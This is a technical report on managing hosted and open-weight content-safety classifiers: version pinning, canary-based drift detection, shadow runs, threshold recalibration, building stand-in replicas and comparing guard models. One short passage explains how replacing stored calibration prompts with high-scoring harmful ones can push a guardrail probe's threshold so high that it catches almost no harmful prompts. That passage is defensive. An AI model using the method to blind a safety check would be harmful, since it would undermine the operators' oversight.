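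The researchers found 37 suspected changes, none on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints. The August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o showed no change between June and December 2025, so OpenAI seems to have kept its promise in that period. This does not show what happened to Liu's GPT-4o judge in June 2026. A GPT-4o endpoint on Microsoft's Azure did show a change. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable because anyone can download the files. One host, Nebius AI, told the researchers that it makes changes regularly. The researchers counted only large jumps, so they may have missed smaller changes, and their method cannot distinguish a change of model from a change of hardware.

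Users who download a classifier can pin its files by naming a commit in their code, which identifies the exact state of a repository at one moment. A branch name such as "main" isn't enough because, like an alias, it moves to new files. A file hash is a checksum of one file, and it changes if even one number in the model changes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* identified its downloadable judges by revision hash, so another team can get the same weights.

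The publisher signs the file with a secret key, and the user checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the file came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. It does not pin the user to one version, because the publisher can sign a new version and the check will succeed for both.

| Pin | What it fixes | What can still change |
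|---|---|---|
| Alias | The name in the user's code | The model |
| Hosted snapshot | The model, if the supplier keeps its promise | The supplier's hardware and software, and whether the model is available |
| Commit or file hash | The model's weights | The user's own prompt, threshold and software |
| Signature | The publisher's identity | The version, whenever the publisher signs a new one |

### What else has to stay the same

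If a classifier takes its definition of harm from a written prompt, its verdicts can change even when its weights do not, so the prompt needs a version too. *Who Drifted* simulated a supplier quietly changing its policy by keeping the same judge and the same scale from 0 to 4, but telling the judge to choose the lower score whenever it was unsure between two. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues at Uber, 2026) describes copying each guardrail's policy text into a frozen snapshot, so that later edits to the original do not reach production.

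A prompt that suits one version may not suit the next. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* reports that Mistral Small 3.2 gave nearly every research proposal the same score. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning raised the standard deviation of its scores from 0.31 to 0.53, but made no difference to version 3.1.

The steps before and after the model also affect the results. A pipeline that starts sending whole articles instead of their first paragraphs will get different scores from the same classifier. The record should include the threshold, the software that runs the model and the numerical precision it uses. Pinning the model's name would not have helped with the 2025 faults in Anthropic's infrastructure, which degraded up to 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*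 (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026).

Some guardrails are probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity instead of the text, so they also depend on that model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, replaced the language models while keeping the probes and their thresholds fixed. They had set each threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts. After the replacement, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of their 18 main comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, so a test of ranking alone would not have revealed the problem.

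### How many canaries are enough?

A canary set can reveal a change that the supplier has not announced. Suppose a change flips the classifier's decision on a share p of all inputs. A randomly chosen canary keeps its old decision with probability 1 − p, and n independent canaries all keep theirs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one flip is therefore:

P(at least one flip) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

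| Canaries | Chance of revealing a 1% change | Chance of revealing a 0.1% change |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one canary flip, the user needs about 3/p canaries, where p is the churn rate. If none of 300 canaries flips, churn is probably below 1 percent, but it may not be zero.

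The formula assumes that the canaries are independent and resemble the user's real inputs. Three hundred versions of one insult test little more than a single canary does. It also assumes that the supplier does not recognise the canaries and treat them differently, so the user should keep them private.

The hardest assumption to meet is that an unchanged classifier always repeats its decisions. Hosted language models often do not, partly because the server processes each request in a batch with other customers' requests. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested two pinned versions of Claude Sonnet as judges on Arena-Hard, a benchmark for comparing models' answers. On repeated runs, 5.16 percent of verdicts flipped with one version and 14.71 percent with the other. At those rates, a set of 300 canaries would produce about 15 or 44 flips without any update, and an update that changed 1 percent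 of decisions would add only three, too few to distinguish from the rest. The user should first measure the rate of flips without an update and investigate only when flips clearly exceed it.

Canaries that score close to the threshold are more sensitive to small changes in the classifier. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, an update lowers every score by 0.03, and one comment in 200 scored between 0.50 and 0.53 before the update. A random set of 300 comments has about a 78 percent chance of containing at least one that drops below the threshold. If the user instead picks 300 comments with old scores spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.55, about 90 will drop below it.

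That would be 30 percent of the canaries, although the update changed only 0.5 percent of decisions on ordinary comments. The canary set is therefore good at detecting a change but overstates churn. It would also miss an update that stopped recognising threats the old version had scored at 0.95. A user can add a random set to estimate churn and a collection of serious, known abuses to catch such failures. Saving the scores as well as the decisions makes the canary set more sensitive, because scores can shift before any decision changes.

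Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues apply the same idea to language models. They look for "border inputs", prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost tied. At the lowest randomness setting, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. After even a tiny change to the model, it usually returns the same one every time. With five such prompts and three replies to each, the researchers estimate that an hourly check would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. They monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One matched Together AI's announced redirect of a Mistral model. A developer with a hosted judge could use this cheap check to decide when to run a larger test, but it does not show whether the verdicts got better or worse.

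Canary checks sometimes find an obvious problem rather than a subtle one. In the essay-marking study *LLM Judges as Raters*, all 12 checks on Claude Sonnet 4 failed because the provider had stopped serving that model to the researchers. The study had also predicted silent drift, but its results refuted that prediction.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a control set for benchmarks that keep adding models, such as HELM. Whenever the operators add a model, they should rescore the control set with the current classifier. If the results differ, they should rescore every earlier model and either remove any result they cannot rescore or mark it as outdated. This is manageable while the classifier is still available. Rescoring the 185,000 continuations that HELM's 37 models had generated for this test would take a little over five hours at ten requests a second.

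### Choosing samples with MASA

A canary set shows that something changed, but the user needs inputs with known correct labels to learn which kinds of mistakes became more common. *Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method called MASA for measuring these shifts with fewer paid requests.

MASA estimates a confusion matrix, a table showing how often each true label receives each predicted label. For a harm classifier, the four entries are harmful messages flagged, harmful messages missed, harmless messages flagged and harmless messages passed. The shift is the new matrix minus the old one. If the classifier now misses 2 percent more and wrongly flags 2 percent less, the matrix shows the change even if accuracy is the same.

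The method first divides the labelled inputs into groups by true label and difficulty. A cheap model can estimate the difficulty. MASA then gives more of its budget to the groups in which the classifier's answers vary most. The uncertainty σ of a group is:

σ² = 1 − (sum of the squared shares of each predicted label)

σ² is 0 if the classifier gives every input in a group the same label, and 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5 if it flags half of them. The best number of samples from each group is proportional to the group's share of the data multiplied by σ. The table applies this rule to an invented dataset and a budget of 1,000 requests.

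| Group | Share of data | Share the classifier flags | Uniform sampling | Best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, easy | 80% | 1% | 800 | 512 |
| Harmless, hard | 10% | 30% | 100 | 295 |
| Harmful, easy | 5% | 99% | 50 | 32 |
| Harmful, hard | 5% | 50% | 50 | 161 |

The user does not know in advance how the new version will behave in each group, so MASA estimates this as it runs. It first sends two inputs from each group and estimates σ, then picks the group for the next request. The selection rule adds a bonus for groups with few samples, since early estimates may be wrong. After each request, MASA updates its estimates and picks again until the budget runs out.

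The researchers tried MASA on commercial services for sentiment, facial emotion and speech. They had tested 36 pairs of a service and a dataset in spring 2020 and again in spring 2021, and accuracy had changed by more than 1 percent in 12 of them. For those 12, MASA needed 51 to 94 percent fewer samples than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. It needed about 1,100 samples instead of 18,500 for Google's speech service on one set of spoken digits, but still needed 10,300 for Amazon's sentiment service on film reviews.

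None of these services was a safety classifier, so the savings may differ for one. MASA also needs a large labelled dataset, which many users of a free moderation service do not have. It does not measure churn either. If a new version catches five harmful messages that the old one missed, and misses five that the old one caught, the confusion matrix stays the same.

### From a shadow run to a release

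Before using a new version on live messages, a developer can run it on a fixed set of tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends including the product's most important tasks and its past failures, and rerunning the tests whenever the model, the prompt templates or the underlying documents change significantly. *Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that runs such tests on text classifiers. The tool stores the test set with a hash so that every version is tested on the same inputs. In a trial with three successive updates, it flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. A new version could be better overall and still fail more often on inputs whose classification should not have changed.

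The next step is a shadow run, in which the new version scores real messages while the developer still acts only on the old version's scores. The developer can use disagreements between the two to choose which messages to check, but Pal and colleagues warn against counting them as errors, because the old version may be wrong. People have to read the messages to judge which version is right. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for AI in clinical coordination, calls for reviewers who did not design the rule under test and for extra cases near the threshold. It suggests a few hundred cases for each use as a working minimum.

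Suppose a shadow run covers 100,000 messages and the two versions classify 2,000 of them differently. Reviewers read 200 messages that only the old version flagged and 200 that only the new version flagged, without seeing which version flagged each one.

| Disagreement | Messages | Harmful in the sample of 200 | Estimated harmful | Estimated harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the old version flags | 1,200 | 30 | 180 | 1,020 |
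| Only the new version flags | 800 | 160 | 640 | 160 |

The new version would catch about 460 more harmful messages and wrongly block about 860 fewer harmless ones. Most developers would accept it, unless the 180 newly missed messages included something especially serious, such as credible threats. To find harmful messages that both versions miss, reviewers would also have to read some of the messages that both versions passed.

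After the review, the developer may need to reset the threshold. The developer can then apply the new version's decisions to a small share of live messages, and to a larger share if nothing goes wrong. This can reveal effects that a shadow run cannot, such as users rewording questions that the new version has blocked. At Uber, Pal and colleagues stop the release if they detect a regression and keep or restore the previous policy. Uber can always restore an earlier version because it runs its own copy of the classifier and controls the policy text. A customer who uses an alias may have no old version to restore.

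### Why the old flag rate does not restore the old decisions

The quickest way to reset a threshold is to match the old flag rate. If the old version flagged 5 percent of messages, the developer finds the score that 5 percent of messages exceed under the new version and uses that as the threshold. This corrects a uniform shift in the scores but not a change in how the classifier ranks messages.

| Message | Harmful? | Old score | New score |
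|---|---|---|---|
| A direct threat | Yes | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| A crude insult | Yes | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Abuse in new slang | Yes | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| A quotation from a crime novel | No | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| A bad film review | No | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| A recipe | No | 0.05 | 0.02 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the old version flags the first three messages, while the new one flags only the threat. Lowering the new version's threshold to 0.3 makes it flag three messages again, but these are the threat, the insult and the quotation, and it still misses the abuse in slang. No threshold can make the new version reproduce the old decisions, because any threshold low enough to catch the slang also flags the quotation.

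*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* compared the top 30 percent of research proposals chosen by successive versions of three open models. Although the selection rate stayed the same, the selection changed by 37 percent for Qwen, 39 percent for Gemma and 59 percent for Mistral. Some of this change was ordinary inconsistency, and the judges were rating research, not harm. A new version can also make a threshold unusable. The new Mistral version gave 93 percent of proposals the same score, so moving the threshold past that score would flip all of those decisions.

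The paper proposes choosing the remedy with a test of about 200 judgments. If the scores have bunched together, the user should not adopt the new judge. If the order has changed by more than the judge's normal inconsistency, the user should rescore the items. A new threshold or conversion formula is enough only if the scores have moved up or down without other changes. The researchers set the cut-offs after seeing some of their data, but the test gave the matching diagnosis for two later pairs of hosted models.

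Matching the flag rate also works only if users keep sending the same mix of messages. If abuse rises from 5 to 8 percent of comments during an election, a site that keeps flagging 5 percent will let more abuse through. Shire and Kim avoid this by setting the threshold on stored harmless prompts instead of live traffic. In all nine comparisons in the first phase of their study, this brought the share of harmless prompts flagged back to the 1 percent target. The probe may still catch fewer harmful prompts than before, and the developer can check this only with labelled harmful examples.

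The stored prompts also need protection. If an attacker replaces 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts with harmful ones that score very highly, a developer who wants to flag only 1 percent of the set will set the threshold near those 10 scores. In Shire and Kim's tests, the probe then caught between 0.6 and 1.7 percent of harmful prompts.

### A contract that the supplier has not signed

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, April 2026) proposed a formal version of such tests for hosted language models. The developer writes a "production contract", a list of measurable requirements for the model's behaviour. The tests are categorised by what could go wrong, and each category has its own pass mark, so a gain in one cannot offset a loss in another. If any category fails, a "compatibility gate" blocks the update or sends it for review. For a guardrail, a developer might require the new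 version to catch every threat in a fixed set and wrongly flag no more than 1 percent of ordinary questions.

The trial was small and did not involve safety classifiers. The researchers wrote 25 programming prompts and ran each by hand three to five times on several Claude models through Anthropic's website, which gave no fixed version identifiers. They chose the pass marks by intuition. Results for tasks involving structured data changed more between models than results for tasks involving databases or passwords, which supports testing the categories separately. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next. The researchers suggest that an unannounced infrastructure change was the cause, but with so few runs, ordinary variation could also explain it.

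By the canary formula, 25 independent prompts have only a 22 percent chance of revealing a change that affects 1 percent of inputs. The trial therefore shows that developers can write such contracts and find some regressions with them, but not how reliably a gate would stop a bad update. A gate also works only if the developer can delay the update. If the supplier changes the model behind an alias, the update is already live when the tests fail, and the developer can only switch to a fallback or adjust the product.

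### The case against pinning

A pinned classifier falls behind new slurs and coded language, just as an abandoned one does. Attackers can also keep reusing any wording that gets past it until the pinned version is changed. Pal and colleagues argue that a static guardrail is unlikely to stay effective as attacks and ordinary users' behaviour change.

Newer versions can also be much better. When OpenAI released its multimodal moderation model in 2024, it reported a 42 percent improvement over `text-moderation-007` on an internal test in 40 languages. The new model did better in 98 percent of them, and its result in Telugu was 6.4 times as high. A site with many Telugu readers that stayed on the old version for consistency would have kept missing abuse that the new one could catch.

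This was OpenAI's own test of how well the model ranked texts, so a customer with a custom threshold could still have lost accuracy until they adjusted it. OpenAI also said scores would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models", which would make later upgrades easier, but its warning about recalibration still applies.

The objection applies strongly to keeping a version indefinitely, but much less to pinning with scheduled upgrades. A developer can test each new version soon after it appears, adopt it if it passes, and keep a shorter procedure for urgent fixes. For filtering or training, the developer can reasonably keep one version for the whole job and upgrade before the next one. A guardrail needs upgrades on a regular schedule. Between upgrades, the developer can add a short list of new slurs without changing the classifier.

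Pinning a version takes little effort. Mozilla.ai's guardrail library, for example, lets developers replace the default alias with the dated snapshot and set their own threshold, according to its page *openai moderation guardrail*. Testing takes much more work. A small site with no labelled messages and nobody to review them may be better off with the alias, because if it pinned a version and never tested another, it would miss the supplier's corrections.

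A pin on a hosted classifier lasts only until the supplier withdraws that version, so the developer has to finish the shadow run and the threshold tests before then.

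## Internal replication of an outside classifier

A developer that still needs an outside classifier after its supplier stops offering it has to replace it with an in-house substitute. The term "replication" is used for four different kinds of project.

| Project | What it preserves | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Archiving the old scores | The exact scores of texts that the classifier has already seen | Score a new text |
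| Self-hosting an open-weight classifier (one with downloadable files) | That model's behaviour, for as long as the developer keeps the files | Reproduce the decisions of a different, closed classifier |
| Training a stand-in on the external classifier's outputs | Most of the old decisions on similar text, including many of the mistakes | Match every decision |
| Building a new classifier from one's own policy and labels | The developer's own definition of harm | Continue the old series of scores |

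Rechecking a published toxicity result requires the archived scores, because even a very good replica of the classifier would give slightly different ones. A developer who has filtered half a corpus with Perspective needs a replica that filters the other half in roughly the same way. A company with a new product has no earlier decisions to match, so it can download an open model or build its own.

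Self-hosting reproduces an external classifier exactly only if that classifier is open. A Cloudflare customer can run the same Llama Guard model that Cloudflare uses, but Jigsaw has not released Perspective's files. Anyone who has downloaded an open classifier can also keep using it after hosts stop serving it. OpenRouter passes requests to companies that host models, and its page *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* shows that no provider has served that NVIDIA guard since 30 November 2026.

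### What an archive keeps

Hartmann and colleagues built a public archive of Perspective scores before the service's closure. Between 22 May and 28 August 2026 they sent Perspective 6,162,826 records from 77 datasets and got scores for 5,897,618, or 95.7 percent. Most of the failures were in languages Perspective does not support, such as Turkish and Finnish. Each record in the archive has the time of the request and six scores, for toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats. The licence lets anyone reuse the scores if they give credit.

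Almost a third of the records come from one English dataset, Civil Comments, so the archive is much better evidence about English comments than about most other kinds of text. The archive could also mix output from two versions of Perspective if Jigsaw retrained the model during those three months. That seems unlikely for a service about to close, but the timestamps alone cannot rule it out.

Hartmann and colleagues want researchers to use the archive only as a fixed reference for historical comparison. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or open-weight classifiers with calibrated scores reported alongside.

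Keeping a small archive takes very few resources. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) saved every raw response from Perspective and reused saved responses instead of sending the same text twice. Its requests were limited to one a second. At that rate, a news site could score 50,000 of its own comments in about 14 hours.

### Building a stand-in

Suppose a news site wants to train its own model to reproduce Perspective's scores. It starts with a random sample of its own comments, because a model trained on another site's comments may misclassify slang that its readers use. If Perspective flags 4 percent of comments, a random sample of 10,000 will include only about 400 flagged ones, so the site adds more comments that score near or above the flagging threshold. It keeps a second random sample for testing and removes from it any comment that also appears in the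 training data.

The site then sends everything to Perspective within a few days, to reduce the chance that Perspective is updated partway through, and saves the raw scores. Scores are more useful for training than decisions. With a threshold of 0.7, for example, comments that score 0.69 and 0.71 get opposite decisions even though Perspective rates them almost the same.

Next, people label some of the comments without seeing the scores. The site can use these labels to correct some of Perspective's mistakes before training and to run a test that does not depend on Perspective. It then trains a small model to predict the corrected scores. Because the model's scale will differ slightly from Perspective's, the site sets a new threshold before comparing the two classifiers' decisions on the test sample.

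| | Stand-in flags | Stand-in passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective flags | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Perspective passes | 100 | 9,500 | 9,600 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The stand-in and Perspective agree on 9,700 of 10,000 comments, or 97 percent, but the stand-in misses half of the comments that Perspective flags. Perspective flags only 4 percent of the comments, so a program that never flagged anything would agree with it on 96 percent.

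Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. Perspective flags 4 percent of comments and the stand-in 3 percent, so if their decisions were unrelated they would agree on 0.04 × 0.03 + 0.96 × 0.97 = 0.9324 of them:

κ = (0.97 − 0.9324) / (1 − 0.9324) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The site should report kappa or, more simply, the share of Perspective's flags that the stand-in repeats.

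Even that share can hide a failure in one language. Suppose 320 of Perspective's 400 flags are on English comments and 80 on German ones, and the stand-in repeats 190 of the English flags (59 percent) but only 10 of the German ones (12.5 percent). The site should make the same comparison for comments that mention religion, sexuality or ethnicity, and for any dialect common among its readers. Small groups need extra test comments, because with only 80 flags the German figure could easily be wrong by 7 points either way.

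Some of the flags that an internal copy misses may have been mistakes by the original classifier. Nogara and colleagues found that Perspective flagged far more tweets in German than in English translations of the same tweets, so a perfect copy would flag German text just as heavily. Human reviewers have to judge whether the missing flags were correct.

### Permission to copy

Before collecting scores for training, the site has to check whether the supplier's terms allow that use. Abraham and Bucknall found that five of nine model providers prohibit certain competitive uses, and it may be unclear whether a private replacement for a service counts as one. The site should keep a copy of the terms that applied when it collected the scores. If the terms forbid training, it can still label its comments itself and build a new classifier.

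Open models usually raise fewer licensing questions. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two guard models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and deploy them. But a model built on another company's model may have several sets of terms. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), users must follow both an open licence and Google's terms for Gemma, the model on which it is based. Datasets have licences too. ToxicChat, a popular collection of real chatbot prompts, has a non-commercial licence, so a company should not assume that it can use the data to train a product's filter.

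### The original's mistakes

A stand-in can agree closely with the original and still be wrong more often. Suppose the original misjudges 10 percent of comments and the stand-in disagrees with it on 5 percent. The stand-in's error rate could be anywhere from 5 percent, if every disagreement corrected a mistake, to 15 percent, if every disagreement introduced one. If the disagreements fell at random, the stand-in would correct 0.5 percent of comments and misjudge another 4.5 percent that the original got right, for an error rate of 14 percent. Training on the original's scores alone gives little reason to expect the best case, so the site needs human labels.

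A classifier can inherit a definition of toxicity without copying any scores, as Detoxify did by training on Jigsaw's competition data. Detoxify covers only seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. Hartmann and colleagues quote its documentation, which warns that the model scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". A forum where friends swear at each other would therefore get many false flags, even if it ran the model on its own computers.

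Newer guards have been trained on judgments from several other models. NVIDIA paid for human labels on much of the training data for Nemotron 3.5, but it filled gaps with invented examples and had three models, from Alibaba, Google and Mistral, judge some of them. The human-written prompts were all in English, and Google's translation service translated them into other languages. A developer who uses the model in Thai therefore depends partly on how well that service translated English abuse, which may be quite unlike the abuse Thai users write.

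### Comparing open guard models

Tests usually rate guard models by F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of harmful items that the guard flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis partnered with NVIDIA to compare open guard models with OpenAI's moderation endpoint. NVIDIA makes several of the guard models tested, but *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* states that Artificial Analysis conducted the analysis independently. The firm sent each model the same 7,232 prompts from three public test sets and published the instructions it used, so others can repeat the test.

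The headline F1 gives the three sets equal weight, so each of the 450 prompts in XSTest, which has many harmless questions that sound dangerous, counts about 11 times as much as each of ToxicChat's 5,083. Developers whose users rarely ask such questions should look at the ToxicChat result separately. Artificial Analysis did not test the guards on models' answers, so the ranking is a poor guide for developers who want to screen answers.

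To measure delay, Artificial Analysis ran the open models on powerful GPUs (the processors used for AI) and sent them one request at a time. The figure for OpenAI's model includes network time because Artificial Analysis had to reach it over the internet. The open models' figures exclude network time and any wait behind other requests, and a small team with a cheaper GPU should expect longer delays.

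Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, report average F1 on five sets of prompts.

| Guard | Parameters | Average F1 on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 89.4 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 88.0 |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 87.7 |
| NemoGuard | 8 billion | 84.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 82.5 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 69.6 |

These figures come from GLiGuard's developers, who trained their model on data from the WildGuard project, which also supplied one of the five test sets. Still, the largest model scored worst and the smallest came close to the best. GLiGuard responded up to 17 times faster than the larger guards because it scores all its labels in one pass, while they generate their verdicts token by token.

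A classifier's speed can depend more on the length of its verdict than on the size of its model. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) presents a method that ran 2.5 times faster than Llama Guard 4 and 16.2 times faster than WildGuard on the same GPU. Llama Guard 4 was therefore about 6.5 times faster than WildGuard despite being larger, probably because WildGuard writes three verdicts. The paper's method needs no guard model. It detects signs of harm from the main model's word probabilities, so it would presumably need checking again whenever the developer changed that model.

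Test results also depend on whether a guard was trained on similar data. Mozilla.ai's page *WildGuard* reports that the guard scored an F1 of 0.96 on data from the collection used to train it and 0.82 on a set from OpenAI. It also reports that WildGuard wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of harmless prompts in XSTest but 79 percent in OR-Bench, another set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A developer who looked only at XSTest would have concluded that WildGuard almost never flags harmless prompts.

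How often a guard's flags are correct also depends on how common harmful messages are. Suppose a guard catches 80 percent of harmful messages and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. On a test set that is half harmful, 94 percent of its flags would be correct. In ToxicChat about 7 percent of prompts are toxic, and at that rate only 55 percent of its flags would be correct. A developer should therefore test a guard on a random sample of the product's own messages before choosing it.

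### Four versions of Llama Guard

Downloading a newer version of the same guard does not always help. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards on more than 100,000 examples written to follow or break over 1,000 rules from companies, professions and governments. The table gives the F1 scores, multiplied by 100, of four generations of Llama Guard on three groups of rules.

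| Version | Messaging platforms | EU data protection law (GDPR) | Code generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 33.1 | 16.1 | 28.3 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 49.7 | 64.4 | 51.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 61.2 | 32.7 | 13.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 6.0 | 39.0 |

Llama Guard 2 caught 60 percent of the privacy violations in the test cases, while Llama Guard 4 caught 3.4 percent. A company that relied on version 2 to catch such violations would have lost most of that detection by upgrading. These guards look for a fixed set of harms, which may not include many breaches of data protection law.

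On the rules of Instagram, which Meta owns, average F1 rose from 0.294 in version 1 to 0.605 in version 4. F1 for misinformation rose the most, from 0.045 to 0.692. But F1 for hate speech fell from 0.777 in version 3 to 0.734 in version 4, so even a site with rules like Instagram's might prefer version 3 if hate speech is its main problem. *RealGuard* (2026) also reports slightly lower scores for version 4 than for version 3, down from 68.8 to 65.5 on harmful requests and from 65.1 to 64.4 on harmful answers.

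Kang and colleagues found that the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had an average F1 of 0.485, against 0.423 for the 8-billion version, and concluded that size does not guarantee better moderation. The comparison is weak evidence because the small model may have been doing little better than guessing. About half of the examples are unsafe, so tossing a coin would give an F1 of about 0.5, and the small model scored between 0.46 and 0.52 in every domain. The Qwen3Guard family is a better example. In *RealGuard*'s tests on harmful answers, its 0.6-billion version scored 79.2 and its 8-billion version 81.3 when both counted "controversial" answers as unsafe.

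### Writing the policy yourself

A guard with fixed categories suits a product only if the product's rules resemble the supplier's. A drug charity may want its chatbot to discuss safe doses, while a children's homework app may not want drugs mentioned at all. Some newer guards, including gpt-oss-safeguard and Nemotron 3.5, take a written policy as input with each message. The charity and the homework app could use the same guard with different policies, and either could change its rules without collecting labels or training a model.

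The guards sometimes misapply such policies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 conversations, each with three versions of a policy, and asked which rules the conversation broke. The best model, GPT-5.5, identified exactly the broken rules in 54.0 percent of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3 percent when some rules created exceptions to others, and 12.9 percent when the policy also used invented concepts.

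Performance in many products would be better than these figures imply. The policies had about 20 rules on average, and a model that judged each rule correctly 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get all 20 right in 54 percent of cases. A site that needs only a decision to block or allow can tolerate some confusion about which rule applies. But the decline from 54.0 to 12.9 percent suggests that a short policy in ordinary words with few exceptions will work better than one full of cross-references.

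OpenAI applied a similarly strict test in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). The larger model matched the correct labels for every policy in 46.3 percent of cases and the smaller in 43.6 percent. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than either model, and that the two models can be slow and expensive to run. It uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content its own similar but slower tool needs to check.

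Letting a guard model reason before its verdict does not reliably help. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) questions the common belief that it does. In NVIDIA's results, Nemotron 3.5's score rose with reasoning from 0.72 to 0.83 on a game developer's policy but fell from 0.86 to 0.73 on a film producer's.

The policy needs its own version number, as does any prompt that defines harm. For example, Artificial Analysis' policy for gpt-oss-safeguard exempts sensitive topics raised for "education, news, fiction, prevention, defense". If an editor deleted "fiction", the guard might start blocking novelists' questions, even though the model file's checksum would stay the same. The developer should save the policy's version number with every verdict and rerun the tests after every edit.

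In Mozilla.ai's library, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard return verdicts without scores, according to its pages *WildGuard* and *gpt-oss-safeguard*. A site that held comments scoring above 0.8 for review and rejected those above 0.95 could not keep either rule after switching to these guards. With gpt-oss-safeguard, it could write a separate policy for each level, but it would have to test whether the guard distinguishes them consistently.

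### Ten requirements and the cost of meeting them

Hartmann and colleagues set out ten requirements for a public successor to Perspective.

| Requirement | What the successor should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record the model, data and metric, and give every release a version that others can cite |
| Validity | State what it measures and where that stops applying |
| Contextuality | Take account of who is speaking, who is the target and what came before |
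| Uncertainty | Return scores that reflect how far people agree |
| Multilinguality | Report performance separately for each language |
| Independence | Stay open-source, free of any one company, and separate from the systems it evaluates |
| Transparency | Open its weights, training data and labelling rules to audit |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with the communities affected and preserve their disagreements |
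| Accountability | Undergo continuous outside audits and publish the corrections |
| Sustainability | Draw funding from several institutions |

They judge that no available classifier is both reproducible and valid. In their view, OpenAI's endpoint is not reproducible, because the model behind its alias may change, and it is not valid either. Detoxify is not valid because of the definition it inherited. Guards such as Llama Guard leave the definition to whoever writes the prompt, and developers seldom track prompt versions.

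Hartmann and colleagues did not test the classifiers against the requirements, and they judged reproducibility somewhat harshly. OpenAI also offers a dated snapshot, and a developer who saves an open guard's files, policy and software can reproduce its outputs very closely. Validity is harder to achieve because it requires evidence that the guard measures the intended kind of harm among a particular product's users. Getting that evidence requires people to label real messages, and to do so again as language changes.

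Hartmann and colleagues do not estimate the cost of their proposal. *TRACE* (2026) gives the number of labelled examples used to train several guards: 10,500 for Google's ShieldGemma, 13,997 for Meta's first Llama Guard, 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard. If three people each spent 20 seconds on every example, labelling ShieldGemma's set would take 175 hours of work and Qwen3Guard's nearly 20,000, which helps explain why developers use other models to produce labels.

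Testing an existing guard takes far less work. Labelling 500 recent messages every quarter, again with three people each spending 20 seconds per message, would take about 8 person-hours. Running the guard may cost more. If a suitable GPU rents for $1 an hour, one machine costs $8,760 a year and a spare doubles that, while OpenAI's endpoint is free. Someone also has to install security updates and respond when the machine fails at night.

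Self-hosting an open guard is usually worthwhile for filtering a corpus or training a model, because a small team can rent the GPU for a few days and then switch it off. The case is weaker for a guardrail that must run around the clock. Many small teams would do better to keep the hosted classifier and have a tested open guard ready to replace it. If the hosted service fails, the product can then send messages to the open guard instead of letting everything through or blocking everyone. Mozilla.ai's *any-guardrail* makes the switch easier by giving different guards a common interface, but the team still has to set each guard's threshold or policy in advance.
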